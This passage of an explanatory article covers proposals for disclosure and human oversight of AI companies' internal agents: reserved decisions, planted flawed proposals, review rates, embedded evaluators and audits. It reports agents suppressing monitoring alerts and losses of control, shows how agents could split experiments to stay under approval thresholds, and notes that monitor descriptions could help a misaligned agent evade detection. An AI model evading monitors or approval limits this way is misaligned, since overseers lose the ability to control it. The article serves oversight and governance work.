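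Pistillo and colleagues also want each company to list the decisions it reserves for people. Their examples include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model internally, weakening the oversight of agents and pausing development because of a risk. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for some decisions but hasn't specified which. With a published list, outsiders could tell when a company quietly handed one of these decisions to its agents.

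A company can reserve a list of decisions for people and still give them little control over its agents. If people must approve any experiment above $1 million, agents can run 20 experiments at $900,000 each and spend $18 million without approval. People may also sign whatever the agents recommend. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to plant flawed proposals and report how often people reject them, and to describe every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people.

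Two further measures cover the choice of research. Companies would report how automated each type of task is and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. This would reveal fully automated projects that Anthropic's company-wide figure of 26% can obscure, but a company could avoid the flag by having a person do one minor task. Companies would also report how much computing agents can use for experiments without approval, which would be harder to get around with token human involvement.

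### A list of questions for companies

Charnock and colleagues propose broader disclosures about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models. The disclosures would also cover models that customers can use, if the company gives those models privileged work such as AI research or producing training data. This is useful because a public model with access to the training cluster can do as much damage there as a secret one.

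If a company can't answer everything, they would start with four questions:

- Which concerning behaviours does it monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards do the internal models have?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

Governments would learn about a model like Anthropic's Model 2 sooner from a company's answer on capabilities. The answers on monitoring and safeguards would show what the company has planned for, but a good plan can fail in use, as OpenAI's monitoring and incident response did during the ExploitGym runs.

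The proportion of reviewed changes is the most informative of the four, but a company can easily raise it without reviewing anything more. If experts review 200 of 1,000 changes, the proportion is 20%. If engineers then combine the 800 unreviewed changes into 50 large ones, it rises to 80%. A company could also meet a target through silent approvals, which were common at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

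Charnock and colleagues considered asking companies for the number of internal deployments and how long each had been active, but gave these questions lower priority. The number of agents matters because 50 human reviews a week would be much closer oversight of 1,000 agents than of 30,000. Their full list does include a question about whether agents usually work without steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, which would help establish how common multi-day runs are.

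They recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record can later be used against them. The California lawsuit partly supports this argument. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and cites the company's own report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But a company that sees its candid reports quoted in a complaint may well publish fewer of them unless the law requires them.

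### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports. In an executive order on 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked his advisers to consider making such evaluators compulsory, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

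METR's assessment of Anthropic's research that autumn suggests what terms a company might accept. METR could state its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact the evidence. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from the assessment that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to work with them again. CalMatters reports that Newsom's panel therefore suggested that the state might assign auditors and withdraw the licences of those who aren't independent enough. State-assigned auditors would have less reason to fear reporting findings that a company dislikes.

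Embedded evaluators can't make up for the lack of human readers. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, or some 1,100 working hours. At ten minutes per transcript, they could have read 6,600, while Anthropic's agents produced an estimated 550 million or more. Evaluators could do more by checking how the company counts its agents, looking for systems without monitors, and planting the flaws needed to measure Apollo's miss rate.

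Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that month that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company could hire an auditor to confirm that its controls exist but not to test whether they catch anything. The accord could still be useful if it gets auditors into companies that have so far admitted none.

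### Objections to disclosure

Charnock and colleagues expect reporting to take the most staff time at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and decide how to report on them, but they don't estimate how much. If a company's risks haven't changed, they would let it mostly confirm its previous report. Planting flaws would take continuing work.

Some disclosures would also give away trade secrets. A sudden rise in the share of computing used by internal models could reveal a new project months before its release, and competitors might speed up their own automation in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rounded or delayed figures and giving the details only to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality. That protects the company, but the public then has to trust the regulators and evaluators who see the details.

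Security is a stronger reason for keeping some details private. A description of what a monitor looks for could help an attacker, or a misaligned agent that reads it, avoid detection. A company could publish an overall miss rate, which reveals much less than a list of the flaws that got through, and show the list only to its evaluators.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies would improve whatever number they had to report. The number may also measure the wrong thing, as Pistillo and colleagues say of the share of code written by AI. Incident counts depend partly on how hard a company searches, and OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control partly reflect its search after July. A company that never searched its old records might report three, and a regulator who compared only the totals would think that company was safer.
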